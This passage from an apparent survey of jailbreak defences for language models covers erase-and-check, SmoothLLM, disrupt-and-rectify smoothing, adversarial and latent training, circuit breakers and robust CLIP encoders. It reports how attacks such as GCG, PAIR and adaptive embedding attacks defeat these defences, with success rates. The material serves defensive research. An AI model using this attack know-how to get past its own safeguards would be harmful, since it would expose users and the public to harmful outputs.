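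Kumar and colleagues delete tokens systematically instead of at random. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request that the filter recognises, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system blocks the prompt. This guarantee doesn't require a vote or an assumption about fragility.

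The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. A 20-token prompt with d = 6 needs 6 checks if the added tokens must come at the end, 105 if they form one block anywhere, and 60,459 if they can be scattered. A small filter running on one graphics card took 0.30 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for up to 6 scattered tokens.

With Llama 2 as the filter, the method certifiably caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, it caught all 120 in the test set. At d = 20, with additions only at the end, the Llama 2 filter correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT filter passed 98%. The guarantee covers only additions of up to d tokens, so it does not protect against a paraphrase that the filter fails to recognise.

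Shortening can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. For example, removing the last four words from "How do I kill time at an airport?" leaves "How do I kill".

### A re-test of both prompt defences

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, re-tested SmoothLLM and erase-and-check alongside their own defence, which alters copies of a prompt, then repairs each one by correcting, paraphrasing, translating or summarising it before the vote. Their method builds on *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which replaced random character changes with rewrites that keep the meaning. The table shows how often PAIR succeeded and how well each system followed ordinary instructions.

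| Defence | Vicuna, attack | Vicuna, instructions | Qwen2.5, attack | Qwen2.5, instructions | GPT-3.5, attack | GPT-3.5, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 38.1% | 32% | 61.6% | 56% | 63.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 19.8% | 24% | 31.3% | 34% | 44.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 19.3% | 6% | 34.4% | 8% | 47.2% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 20% | 36.7% | 10% | 58.0% | 12% | 61.2% |

SmoothLLM again halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna, but on GPT-3.5 it cut the rate by less than half, compared with 29-fold earlier. GCG still succeeded 8.6% of the time on Vicuna, compared with under 1% in the original tests. When Lin and colleagues adapted PAIR to each defence, the attack's success rate rose by at most 8 percentage points.

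The loss of answer quality is much larger than the designers of either older defence reported. Erase-and-check doesn't alter the prompts it lets through, so the halving of Vicuna's score suggests it blocked about half of the ordinary instructions. The figures need independent confirmation on newer models, because Lin and colleagues are promoting a rival method and these models date from 2024 or earlier.

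Their own guarantee also depends on how often the model refuses a single altered copy. To stop an attack 95% of the time with ten copies, their theorem requires a refusal rate of at least 89%. They call this bound tight, but the binomial formula gives about 70%. Either way, nobody knows the refusal rate for an attack they have not yet seen.

### Adversarial training inside the model

Adversarial training requires a new attack at every update, which is very expensive for text. GCG by default uses about 256,000 queries to produce one string. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attack the embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works again. In simplified form, training minimises

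$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta, E(x)+\delta, y\big)\right] + L_{\text{utility}}(\theta),$$

where E(x) is the embedded harmful prompt and y is a safe response. The second term trains the model on ordinary requests so that it stays useful. Xhonneux and Günnemann also describe a version based on preferences between answers, which needs no such data.

They report that robustness to these shifts can carry over to attacks made of real text. This is not guaranteed, because most shifted embeddings correspond to no token, and swapping one token for another can move an embedding much further than ε. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why this kind of training helps, and proposes an extra regulariser.

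Training may also protect against longer attacks than those it used. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that the length of attack a model can withstand grows with the square of the length used in training, so doubling the training length would roughly quadruple the length covered. Attacks also differ in type. In *MixAT*'s (2025) experiments, training on only embedding attacks, or only a limited set of text attacks, generalised less well than training on both.

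*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies the attack to activations inside the model. It splits the network into a first part f, which turns text into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into a response. PGD searches for a change δ to the activations, small in ℓ2 norm, that makes a harmful response more likely. Training then minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), y) for a harmless response y.

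A perturbation budget for activations is harder to interpret than one for pixels. A shift of 8/255 means the same thing for every image classifier, but if training doubles the size of a model's activations, the same ε disturbs them only half as much relative to their size.

### Redirecting harmful representations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains the model's internal representations directly. One part of the training loss pushes the activations on harmful text away from their direction in the original model. Another part keeps the activations on ordinary text and on refusals close to the original. This is meant to disrupt generation whenever the model starts to produce harmful content, whatever the prompt.

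In Llama 3, an 8-billion-weight model, the activations did change direction on harmful text, and often became much larger. Leaving refusals out of the second part increased robustness but made the model less capable. The paper compares this method with a simpler defence that leaves the model unchanged and stops a response when a probe detects a harmful representation.

Language-model defences have again done much worse against attacks adapted to them. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate with unrestricted changes to the embeddings. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports breaking twelve well-known language-model defences fully or substantially. Schwinn cautions that the first result may not carry over directly to ordinary jailbreaks, since a user of a hosted chatbot can change only the text. But the result does contradict the circuit-breaker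 paper's claim of robustness to changes in the embeddings.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that all these approaches still have weaknesses under adaptive testing. It warns that adversarial training can overfit to the attacks used in training, and that attacks may get around a defence tied to particular representations. Adversarially trained image classifiers have a similar overfitting problem when the inner attack is weak.

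### Robust encoders for models that read pictures

Many models that accept pictures use CLIP, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for the language model to read. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes this encoder to give nearly the same output for an attacked image as the original encoder gave for the clean one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\right].$$

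Like the second term of TRADES, this needs no labels. Because the outputs stay close to the originals, designers can swap in the new encoder without retraining the language model. The paper reports that the new encoder has better clean and robust accuracy than earlier robust encoders, including on classification tasks it was not specifically trained for.

This is the most direct transfer of the image methods, since pixels are still continuous and the perturbation budget still applies. It suits cases where an attacker tampers with a picture that an honest user submits. It fits jailbreaks less well, because a user who wants a harmful answer can upload any picture. The encoder also does not defend against attacks in the text, and the paper did not examine how it affects instruction following.

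### What a robustness figure means for text

An image benchmark fixes the set of permitted changes, so robust accuracy has an exact definition even though nobody can compute it. If a jailbreak may contain any text, the strict definition requires a model to refuse a request under every possible phrasing. Researchers instead report how often particular attacks succeed on a list of requests. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM stopped more than 99% of GCG attacks in its designers' tests and 91% in the re-test, but only 48% of PAIR attacks.

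Results for language models are also less certain because a judge has to decide whether each response is harmful, while an image classifier's answer can be checked against a label. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often led to responses saying that the question made no sense, and that several common judges counted these as jailbreaks. More noise could therefore make the defence look worse even when the responses contained nothing harmful.

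There is also no accepted equivalent of AutoAttack for text. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a thorough test has to include human attackers, and that adaptive testing of language-model defences is in a worse state than adversarial machine learning was a decade ago.
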